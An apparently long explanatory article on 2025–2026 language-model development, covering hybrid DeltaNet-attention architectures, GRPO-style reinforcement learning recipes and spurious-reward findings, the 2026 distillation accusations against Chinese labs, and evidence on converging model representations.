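| Math | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Programming | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The hybrid also did better on long texts. On RULER at 64,000 tokens it scored 85.0, against 70.9 for Olmo 3, but Ai2 had also changed how it extended the model to long texts. With the same method for both, the hybrid scored 76.9. At 4,000 tokens it was 3 points behind.

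### The scaling experiments

Ai2 also ran a stricter comparison on smaller models, with identical data and optimizer settings. It trained each design at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, measured the error at five points in each run, and fitted the curve

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. The other two coefficients were too close to tell apart.

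Error falls slowly as data increases, so a 13% difference in B means a much larger difference in the data needed. To shrink the last term to the same value, the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens as the hybrid. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 3.0 times when calculated from opposite ends of the two 95% confidence intervals. When Merrill and colleagues let the exponents vary too, they could no longer distinguish the designs statistically.

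The fitted curves predicted the error of both finished 7-billion-parameter models to within 0.3%. They also imply that the hybrid's advantage grows with model size. The transformer would need 1.3 times as many tokens to match the hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion, though the 70-billion figure is a long extrapolation.

The team tried other designs as well. The table gives the average error in bits per byte of text, so lower is better.

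| Design | 100 million | 760 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid, 3:1 | 0.986 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 0.990 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Transformer | 1.037 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid, 3:1 | 1.012 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Mamba-2 only | 1.036 | 0.750 | 0.718 |

The model sizes in the table are nominal. The hybrid in the 760 million column has 948 million parameters, so the table overstates how well it does for its size. The fitted curves use the true counts. The ratio of layers again made little difference. At 1 billion parameters, hybrids with ratios of 1:1 and 7:1 scored 0.674 and 0.675.

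The Mamba-2 results changed a lot between versions of the paper. In the March version, Merrill and colleagues reported that the Mamba-2 hybrid did worse than the transformer at every size, and that pure Mamba-2 scored 2.39 at 1 billion parameters. Nathan Lambert's summary in Interconnects ranked the designs on that basis. In the revised version, the pure model scores 0.718, and the hybrid beats the transformer at every size up to 760 million parameters and falls behind only at 1 billion. The first results probably came from how the team implemented or trained Mamba-2, not from the design itself. A lab that trusted the first ranking would have rejected Mamba-2 hybrids on faulty evidence, and labs that copied its choice would have repeated the mistake.

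A smaller independent study found much less benefit from hybrids. Kirouane (2026), in *Does the Mixer Matter?*, trained Greek-English models with about 120 million parameters on 3 billion tokens, with three runs of each design. The 3:1 Gated DeltaNet hybrid showed no consistent gain over a model with attention in every layer. Its error was 0.001 higher in Greek and 0.006 lower in English, and it took 25% more GPU time. A 1:1 hybrid lowered the error by 0.010 in Greek and 0.014 in English. Adding experts to the 3:1 hybrid lowered the error far more, by 0.08 and 0.11.

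Several differences between the two studies could explain this. Kirouane compared hybrids with full attention instead of sliding windows, used texts of only 2,048 tokens, and kept the parameter counts closer. He also didn't tune each design separately. Still, a small lab that got his results would have had good reason to keep the transformer.

### Why a hybrid might learn faster

Ai2's explanation starts with what each kind of layer can compute. Suppose a program stores numbers in five variables, swaps pairs of them many times, and then prints one of them. Working out the printed value requires following the swaps in order. Merrill and colleagues explain that, if a widely believed but unproven conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for programs of every length. Gated DeltaNet with the swap rule can, but unlike attention, it can't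 look up an arbitrary entry in a long enough list.

A hybrid can do both. It can also combine them by following a variable through the swaps and then using its value to find an entry in the list. When the team trained small models on these tasks, the hybrid was almost perfect on all of them. Without the swap rule, its accuracy on the combined task fell to 57% at the longest length tested, compared with 50% for guessing.

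The proof covers models that answer immediately. A model that reasons in writing can get around the limit by recording the variables after every swap, but this takes more text. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves a related advantage for hybrids without relying on the conjecture, and the result holds even if the models can write very short notes.

It is less obvious why following swaps should help with MMLU. Merrill and colleagues suggest that predicting text consists of many small tasks, some of which a given design can't represent exactly. The model then has to memorize common cases, which takes more examples. If a share ε of the tasks is like this, and each needs T′ examples instead of T, the data coefficient in a simple version of their model is proportional to

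(1 − ε)·T^β + ε·T′^β.

If the hybrid can represent every task and memorizing takes 100 times as many examples, the transformer would have to be unable to represent about 8% of tasks to produce the measured difference in B. That share seems high if those tasks resemble following swaps, though the team warns against taking exact numbers from such a simplified model.

A more serious problem is that the swap rule made almost no difference in the language models. At 1 billion parameters, the hybrid scored 0.669 with it and 0.667 without it. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory. They suggest that Gated DeltaNet may have some other benefit, or that even the ordinary version may be able to solve some problems that transformers can't. The evidence that the hybrid learns faster is therefore stronger than the evidence for their explanation of it.

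### Which tokens the hybrid predicts better

In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) looked for the source of the gain by giving both finished models the same prose, computer code and markup and comparing their error on each token. The hybrid's error was 0.038 lower on content words, such as nouns and adjectives, and 0.024 lower on function words, such as "the" and "of". This means it gave the actual next token about 3.9% and 2.4% more probability, respectively. The difference between content and function words remained after Li and Merrill adjusted for word frequency, difficulty and earlier appearances in the text.

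The hybrid's advantage nearly disappeared where a token completed a long phrase that had already appeared, since attention can copy the token from the earlier occurrence. The advantage was also smaller on closing brackets than on opening ones. In artificial tests, the hybrid did better at remembering which person had which role, and the transformer did better at closing a bracket or tag.

Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) reports a similar comparison of models with 1 billion parameters. The hybrid did best on meaningful words that were not repeats, and a purely recurrent model also beat the transformer on them. The recurrent model did worst on repeated tokens. This is good evidence that the two kinds of layer complement each other. It is weaker support for the theory about swaps, because a better memory for people and objects would help predict meaningful words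 even if nothing in the text changed places.

### What went wrong after pretraining

Ai2 then put the hybrid through most of the post-training it had developed for Olmo 3. It trained the hybrid first on long worked solutions, then on direct answers, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training). The table shows the hybrid's score minus Olmo 3's at the same stage.

| Test | After worked solutions | After preference training |
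|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | +5.6 | +4.5 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | +5.1 | +13.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −2.3 | +3.2 |
| MATH | −0.6 | −6.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | −2.4 | −10.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | −3.4 | −13.4 |

The hybrid kept its gains in knowledge but fell behind Olmo 3 in extended reasoning. After the middle stage, it had matched or slightly outscored Olmo 3 on both AIME tests, so the large gap opened during preference training, which used identical data for both models.

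Lambert, who led the post-training, offered a guess in Interconnects. Much of the early training data is distilled from stronger "teacher" models. The best model overall is often not the best teacher, and different student models may need different teachers. Ai2 had refined its recipe on a series of transformers and kept what worked for them, so that data may suit a transformer better than a hybrid. If so, giving both models the same recipe looks fair but favors the older design, much as untuned training settings do.

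Nobody has tested this guess by training both models on data from several teachers. The software could also be a cause, because the hybrid's scores dropped sharply under the usual settings of vLLM, the program Ai2 used to run it. The team suspects a build-up of rounding errors, which Sun had warned about at MiniMax. Storing the memory with more digits brought the scores back to a similar level. The alternative, switching off an optimization called compilation, made the hybrid much slower.

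That slowdown matters most in reinforcement learning. Merrill and colleagues measured the speed of both models and projected how much GPU time each would spend generating text in a full run. The hybrid's figures are for generation with compilation turned off.

| Length in tokens | Olmo 3, GPU-hours | Hybrid, March version | Hybrid, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2,700 | 1,400 | 1,300 |
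| 8,000 | 9,100 | 4,300 | 3,700 |
| 16,000 | 18,200 | 16,000 | 13,100 |
| 32,000 | 73,800 | 93,900 | 58,900 |

Even in March, the hybrid used more GPU time than the transformer only at 32,000 tokens, though that length matters most for extended reasoning. At that length, it needed 64 GPUs to the transformer's 96 because it stores less for each conversation, but each GPU ran only about half as fast.

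### What a twofold gain is worth

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the pretraining gain remains. Pretraining each model took about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, or about 180,000 GPU-hours if we assume that a GPU does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The table adds one reinforcement learning run at 32,000 tokens and is calculated as if Ai2 had stopped pretraining once the hybrid matched Olmo 3.

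| Case | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 180,000 | 73,800 | – |
| Hybrid, 49% fewer tokens, March software | 91,800 | 93,900 | 27% |
| Hybrid, 35% fewer tokens, March software | 117,000 | 93,900 | 17% |
| Hybrid, 49% fewer tokens, revised figures | 91,800 | 58,900 | 41% |
| Hybrid, 35% fewer tokens, revised figures | 117,000 | 58,900 | 31% |

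With the March software, a nearly twofold gain in pretraining shrinks to a saving of about a quarter. Developers also repeat reinforcement learning while working on a recipe, and each run took 20,100 more GPU-hours with the hybrid than with the transformer. Five runs would have cancelled the saving, or four if the hybrid needed only 35% fewer tokens. With the revised figures, each run adds to the saving.

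The estimate leaves out the weaker reasoning and the engineers' time, which may matter more. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 88,200 GPU-hours saved in pretraining are worth about $176,000, which would not pay a team of specialists for many months. But adapting the software costs about the same whatever the model's size, while the saving grows with the training run. For a run 100 times as expensive, the same percentage saving would be worth nearly $18 million. Switching from the transformer could therefore make sense for a large lab but not for a small one.

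### Signs that switching is getting cheaper

The projected GPU-hours for reinforcement learning with the hybrid at 32,000 tokens fell by 37% between the two versions of the paper. Some of the drop may come from a change in the test setup, since the versions describe different GPUs, but the team also reports that improvements to vLLM recovered much of the lost speed. If compilation could stay on, the revised projection would fall further, to 44,200 GPU-hours, 40% less than for Olmo 3. Such improvements weaken the lock-in, as does Moonshot's contribution to vLLM.

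A developer can also convert a trained transformer instead of starting again. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, describe a method from November called FlashMorph2, which has four stages:

1. Give every attention layer a linear counterpart, and train it to reproduce the attention layer's output.
2. Choose which layers should keep full attention.
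3. Train the resulting hybrid to match the original model's probabilities for the next token.
4. Train it further on long texts.

The second stage is new. Earlier methods mostly evaluated layers one at a time, or blended the two kinds of layer in a way the finished model never would. FlashMorph2 tests complete hybrids and adjusts their parameters as it goes, so it can account for how the layers work together. In tests on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, it scored an average of 2.4 points higher on RULER than its predecessor. Choosing the layers took at most 3.6 GPU-hours for models of up to 8 billion parameters, not counting the other three stages.

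A lab that converts a transformer doesn't have to pretrain a second model, but it gives up the savings that Ai2 measured because it has already pretrained the transformer. The converted model is still cheaper to run on long texts. Lan and colleagues tested long texts, recall, language modeling and common sense, but they did not report on extended reasoning, where Olmo Hybrid had its worst results.

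## Shared post-training recipes

Ai2 put Olmo Hybrid through post-training stages familiar to most other developers. For the final stage, labs have largely settled on the family of algorithms that DeepSeek started with GRPO in 2024. Most of these methods are public, so they are easy to copy. A lab can also copy a rival's model more directly by training on its answers.

### From example answers to checkable tasks

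Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the pretrained model trains on requests paired with good answers from people or a stronger model.

In the second stage the model learns from preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In the classic version, developers train a separate reward model on these choices. It gives every answer a score r, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

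1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A's score is higher by 1, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is about 73%. Reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring answers. OpenAI combined these two stages in InstructGPT in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Some developers, including Ai2, skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs.

The third stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The program compares the model's answer to a math problem with the known solution, or runs tests on the model's code, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for an incorrect one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). No person has to judge each answer, so a developer can run it on a very large scale.

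### How GRPO scores answers

A reward of 1 means little until one knows how hard the question was. PPO, the older standard algorithm, estimates the expected reward with a second neural network called the critic. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each one with the group's average. Zihe Liu, Jiashun Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, a review of GRPO and its variants, give the formula as

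advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes eight answers.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Average reward | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

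Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. A rare success on a hard question or a rare failure on an easy one therefore has a large effect. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

GRPO keeps a safety limit from PPO called clipping. For every token, the algorithm divides the new probability by the old one. At the usual setting of 0.2, it stops reinforcing a token in a good answer once that ratio passes 1.2. A token with a probability of 10% can rise to about 12% before this happens, but one at 0.1% can rise only to about 0.12%.

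### How the recipe spread

DeepSeek described GRPO in a February 2024 paper on a math model. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which showed that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length before answering, but OpenAI didn't publish the method. DeepSeek published a method with its R1 model in January 2025, the same month Moonshot released Kimi k1.5. Both models were trained on checkable tasks without a critic. The two labs probably didn't copy each other's finished systems, although Moonshot could have read the GRPO paper.

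After R1, the method spread fast. Liu and colleagues count hundreds of publications on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025. That October, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek's recipe with several closely related ones, including DAPO and the recipes behind Mistral's Magistral and MiniMax's M1. Developers also used more compute for this stage. An early version of R1 used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3.

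DeepSeek has since changed its recipe. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company still fine-tunes a model and then applies GRPO, with settings close to its earlier ones, but it does this separately for each of many specialist models in areas such as math and programming. It then uses on-policy distillation to train one student model from more than ten specialists, replacing the final round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks that it used for V3.2.

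In ordinary distillation the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. Here the student writes the text, and a specialist supplies the probability it would have given each possible next token. Training reduces the sum

w₁·D(student, teacher 1) + w₂·D(student, teacher 2) + …,

where the weights w reflect each specialist's importance. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For each possible token it takes p·log(p/q), where p is the student's probability and q the teacher's, and adds up the results. If the teacher favors one of two tokens by 90% to 10% and the student is split 50–50, D is 0.51. Once the student has moved to 80–20, D is 0.04.

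The student gets a detailed correction at every token, while GRPO gives one score to the whole answer. DeepSeek computes D over the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, because estimates that needed less computation had often made training unstable. The company credits the idea to earlier research and says the method avoids the loss of quality that often comes from mixing tasks in reinforcement learning. But its description of the change doesn't compare the method with the old final round, so other labs that adopt it will need to run that test themselves.

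V4 also has no conventional reward model. For tasks that a program can't check, the model grades answers itself against a written rubric, and reinforcement learning trains it to grade as well as to answer. DeepSeek reports that this requires only a small set of human judgments. The early part of the recipe has stayed the same, while the parts that deal with human preferences and combining skills are still changing.

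### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a popular Alibaba model, improved even when the rewards had nothing to do with the answers. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps and changed only the rule for giving rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems.

| The program rewards an answer if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
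|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| It matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

In the same experiments, Meta's Llama models and Ai2's OLMo 2 mostly improved little or got worse with random or wrong rewards, though correct rewards did help OLMo.

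Shao and colleagues looked for an existing behavior of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that training could amplify. In 65% of its answers, the model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with random rewards, 95.6% of its answers included code. The team also made the original model, without this training, begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its score by 15 points, to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered a Llama 3.1 model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

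Qwen models had become the standard test subject for this kind of research, so a study could report a 20-point gain from a new reward while showing almost nothing about the reward. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, training on a single example and training on the model's own majority answers. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on others. Many papers that seem to support each other may therefore amount to a single test of an unusual model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that several such papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, measure gains from too low a starting point. A model trained to reason better should at least outperform the original model with a good prompt.

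These findings don't undermine the central idea of rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

### Why random rewards can work

Several groups have since repeated the experiment, and they disagree about the cause. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. They argue that random rewards cancel out on average, but clipping leaves more room for already likely tokens to increase in probability, so training strengthens behaviors the model already had, such as writing code.

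Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite. In their runs, the model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. They think the model's strength matters more, because a strong model writes fewer wrong answers and random rewards therefore have fewer chances to reinforce them. As evidence, they trained a Llama model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's answers. It improved both with and without clipping. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed after about 150.

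Another possibility is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarizes evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 60% of the wording of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for only 3.8%. It also notes that on a test without this contamination, only correct rewards gave steady gains.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that layers 18 to 20 triggered the model's recall of memorized answers, and they could strengthen or weaken that recall by adjusting particular neurons there. During training with wrong rewards, the model became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 problems and worse at predicting the full text. On problems the model had not seen, accuracy rose only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or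 random. Yan and colleagues suspect that the model had merely learned to lay out its solutions better.

Memorized answers can't explain everything, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and OLMo 2, one of the models that had not responded to random rewards in the original study. It compared a version from the end of pretraining with one from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of mid-training on selected data. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. Training on answers written by the earlier version raised the earlier version's score by 0.6 points on average and the later version's by 4.5. Training on answers written by the later version raised the earlier version's score by 2.9 points and the later version's by 13.7.

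Both versions received identical answers and rewards, so the number of wrong answers that happened to be rewarded can't explain the difference. Something in the mid-training data had made the model easier to improve. The results also varied widely between runs. The later version started at 13.5% and gained an average of 4.5 points across one set of runs, but the best run in that set reached 80.0%. A team that ran the experiment only once could easily have concluded that random rewards do nothing, or that they improve the model dramatically.

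*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that in a small artificial setting, training with random rewards on a broad range of prompts made a model's output more erratic and sharply reduced its abilities. The cause of Qwen's gains is still unknown, and may be a mixture of memorization, behaviors learned in pretraining and luck. Researchers had published many papers on Qwen before anyone knew that it would improve under almost any reward.

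### Adjustments that contradict each other

Liu and colleagues began by listing disagreements over how to train models with reinforcement learning. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Dr. GRPO, a variant, omits this step because it introduces a bias. REINFORCE++ normalizes across the whole batch of questions instead of within each group. GRPO gives every answer equal weight, so each token in a 100-token answer counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token answer, while DAPO gives every token equal weight. Each version's developers reported that it worked better.

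The team, mostly at Alibaba, tested these choices in one software framework. It used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, both freshly pretrained and after post-training, three training sets of 5,000 problems each (easy, medium and hard), and six math benchmarks. Most of the adjustments turned out to help in some settings and not in others:

- **Dividing by the standard deviation.** On easy problems nearly all answers are right, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it inflates the updates. With seven of eight answers correct it triples them. Leaving it out made training steadier on easy problems and hardly mattered on hard ones.
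- **Equal weight for every token.** This helped freshly pretrained models. Models that had already been through post-training mostly did better with equal weight for every answer.
- **A looser clipping limit.** DAPO raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28. This helped models after post-training, but had little effect on freshly pretrained ones or made them worse.
- **Ignoring answers that run too long.** This helped with a limit of 8,000 tokens and much less with a limit of 20,000.

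The third item includes the clearest case of copying. Liu and colleagues observe that most researchers simply took the limit of 0.28 from DAPO. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 0.28 worked best for the larger model, but the smaller one did best at 0.32, the highest value they tried. A limit of 0.2 often held back words that tend to open a new line of reasoning, such as "therefore", "if" and "but", while 0.28 mostly affected words like "is" and "the". So there was a good reason to raise the limit, but not to use the same value for every model.

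They then combined two adjustments: subtracting the group's average reward but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and giving every token equal weight. With the basic PPO formula and no critic, this recipe did better than GRPO and the more elaborate DAPO on freshly pretrained models. Some of DAPO's extra parts were therefore unnecessary, at least in these tests.

However, the tests have the weakness Shao and colleagues warned about. All the models were from the Qwen family, and MATH-500 was one of the six benchmarks. Yan and colleagues found the same signs of memorization in Qwen3-8B as in the older Qwen model. Liu and colleagues say their conclusions may not hold for other model families. Their study is good evidence that the popular advice was inconsistent, but weaker evidence that their own recipe is the best replacement.

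### Ceilings and speed

Khatri and colleagues, several of them at Meta, asked what happens to such adjustments at larger budgets. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and measured the share of 1,000 held-out math problems that it solved. To each run they fitted the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting score, C is the computing spent so far, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the amount of computing that brings half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the score climbs.

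A short test can favor the method with the lower ceiling. Suppose two methods both start at 0.20 and have a B of 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and gets halfway from 0.20 to that ceiling in 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.60 but needs 3,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the first leads by 0.35 to 0.30. They are tied at 5,000, and after 16,000 the second leads by 0.54 to 0.48. A lab with only enough compute for the short test will pick the first method, even though the second does better in longer runs.

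| Choice | What changed in the experiments |
|---|---|
| GSPO's or CISPO's formula for the updates, instead of DAPO's | Much higher ceiling |
| More precise (32-bit) numbers in the model's last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Larger batches | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Updating the model while it is still writing answers | Much faster, nearly the same ceiling |
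| Normalizing by group, by batch or not at all | Little difference |
| 8, 16, 24 or 32 answers per question, with the same total | Little difference |

The dispute over normalization therefore looks mostly like indifference at this scale.

CISPO and the 32-bit fix both came from MiniMax. Ordinary clipping drops a token from the update if it passes the limit. CISPO caps the token's weight instead, so the model can still learn from it. The 32-bit fix addresses a mismatch in token probabilities. Labs usually generate answers with one program and train with another, and small rounding differences make the two programs compute different probabilities for the same token. This distorts the ratio that the algorithm depends on.

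Khatri and colleagues combined the best options, all existing methods, into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then put back one old choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions now reached about the same ceiling, within a margin of error of 0.02, and differed mainly in speed. Going back to DAPO's formula lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but barely changed the ceiling. The 32-bit fix made little difference in this model either, though it still helped in a larger mixture-of-experts model. As with the parts of a transformer, the benefit of each piece depended on the rest of the recipe.

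A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run also closely predicted its score at 100,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested such forecasts again and found them reliable in math up to twice the computing already used, but less so in programming and planning. It also reports that the score levels off only very late, after more computing than most projects have available. Few groups can therefore measure a ceiling directly, and for most of them a straight line on a logarithmic scale fits the data as well as the curve does.

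ScaleRL is closer to discovery than to herding, because the team borrowed every part and then tested whether each one helped. But the testing was expensive and came more than a year after DeepSeek published GRPO. Until then, smaller groups had little choice but to rely on short tests or other labs' claims.

### What passes from one lab to another

Distillation lets a lab give its model a skill without working out how to teach it. If a strong model writes 100,000 solutions to programming problems and a weaker model trains on them, the weaker one picks up many of the strong model's methods, along with its habits of phrasing and some of its mistakes. Shao and colleagues suspect that Qwen's habit of reasoning in Python came from similar examples in its pretraining data.

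Training on a rival's outputs is different from using its published method, and both are different from learning only that something is possible.

| What the second lab gets | Example | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's outputs | The Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers | Little, for the skills that the outputs show |
| A published method | GRPO | Its own data and settings, and whether the method suits its model |
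| The knowledge that something can work | OpenAI's o1 | The method itself |

When labs know only that a goal can be achieved and each find the same method, their agreement is independent evidence that the method works. Training on a teacher model's outputs makes models alike whether or not the teacher's approach was good.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 two American companies accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission. OpenAI did so on February 12 in a memo to the US House select committee on China. According to Bloomberg's report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI described "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs and said DeepSeek was using disguised methods to get around its defenses. According to a Reuters report carried by The News of Pakistan, OpenAI also wrote that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its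 models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three labs of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and its ban on use in China.

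| Lab | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against rubrics, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, programming, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming agents and tool use |

Some of the alleged requests closely match the recipe described above. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would supply worked solutions for fine-tuning, and grade answers, which would supply rewards for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's V4 report, two months later, described a model that itself grades answers against rubrics. Anthropic doesn't say which DeepSeek model the exchanges were for, so the resemblance doesn't establish a link. Anthropic also says MiniMax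 redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The US government took up the issue in April. In a memo reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios named China among the foreign actors running such campaigns. In written testimony to the House committee that month, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, said Google and xAI had made similar accusations and described R1 as the product of a distillation attack. Other groups have since improved their own models with the method DeepSeek published, so the method works whether or not R1 also learned from OpenAI's outputs.

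The accusers have the most access to the evidence, such as payment records and network addresses, but outsiders can't check most of it. The accusers also compete with the labs they accuse, and Anthropic uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. Its statement includes no response from the three labs. Anthropic does acknowledge that companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models.

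If the accusations are accurate, they help explain why models from different companies behave alike as agents and programmers. They don't explain the similar architectures, because Claude's answers don't reveal how many experts it has or how its attention works. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a lab gained from them. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model without Claude's answers and compare the two.

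## Whether models' internal representations converge

A model represents each input as long lists of numbers. Training starts from random parameters, so even two networks with the same design can end up with completely different numbers. Even so, some researchers think that models are coming to organize the world in the same way, because they are all learning about the same world. That would be a kind of discovery, though it would happen in training rather than be made by a developer.

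### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data for different purposes. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the paper's analogy, photos and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough model of either should recover the same reality behind them.

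Researchers compare the relationships between items within each model, because they can't compare the numbers directly. The seventh entry in one model's vector doesn't correspond to the seventh entry in another's. Suppose a vision model processes some photos and a language model processes their captions. For a photo of a cat, the vision model's two nearest photos show a tiger and a fox. For the cat's caption, the language model's two nearest captions describe a tiger and a dog. One of the two neighbors matches, so the cat scores 0.5. The average score over all the items is the neighbor overlap.

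Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, measuring how many of each item's ten nearest neighbors the two models shared. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16, or 1.6 neighbors in ten. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 (10/1,023), so the result is far above chance but far below full agreement. The team left open how to interpret it. They also compared 78 vision models with each other and found that those that did well on many tasks resembled one another, while the weak ones varied more.

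The paper suggests three pressures toward convergence. The first is the number of tasks, since each extra task rules out some representations. Many can separate cats from dogs, but fewer can also tell breeds apart and judge distances. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, a large network is more likely to be able to express it, whereas two small networks may settle on different approximations. The third is simplicity. A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to favor simple fits, and there are fewer of those.

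Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world. Some models learn by judging whether two observations, a and b, tend to occur together. Under certain conditions, the similarity such a model assigns to them approaches

log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

plus a constant. If beaches and sand each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, the ratio is 50 and its logarithm is 3.9. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, these rates are the same for images and text, so both kinds of model learn the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, and many captions fit the same photo, so the proof doesn't cover the models that the team tested.

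The paper also acknowledges causes of similarity that have little to do with reality. Researchers share preferences about how to build AI, and often aim to reproduce human abilities. The hardware lottery, in which ideas succeed because they suit the available hardware, may also make models more alike.

### Correcting for chance

Another common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposed. For each model, researchers make a table of how similar every input is to every other, after subtracting averages. If the tables are K and L,

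CKA = (sum of Kᵢⱼ × Lᵢⱼ) / √((sum of Kᵢⱼ²) × (sum of Lᵢⱼ²)).

The CKA score is 1 if one table of similarities is a multiple of the other. CKA is a global measure because it uses all the similarities, while neighbor overlap is local.

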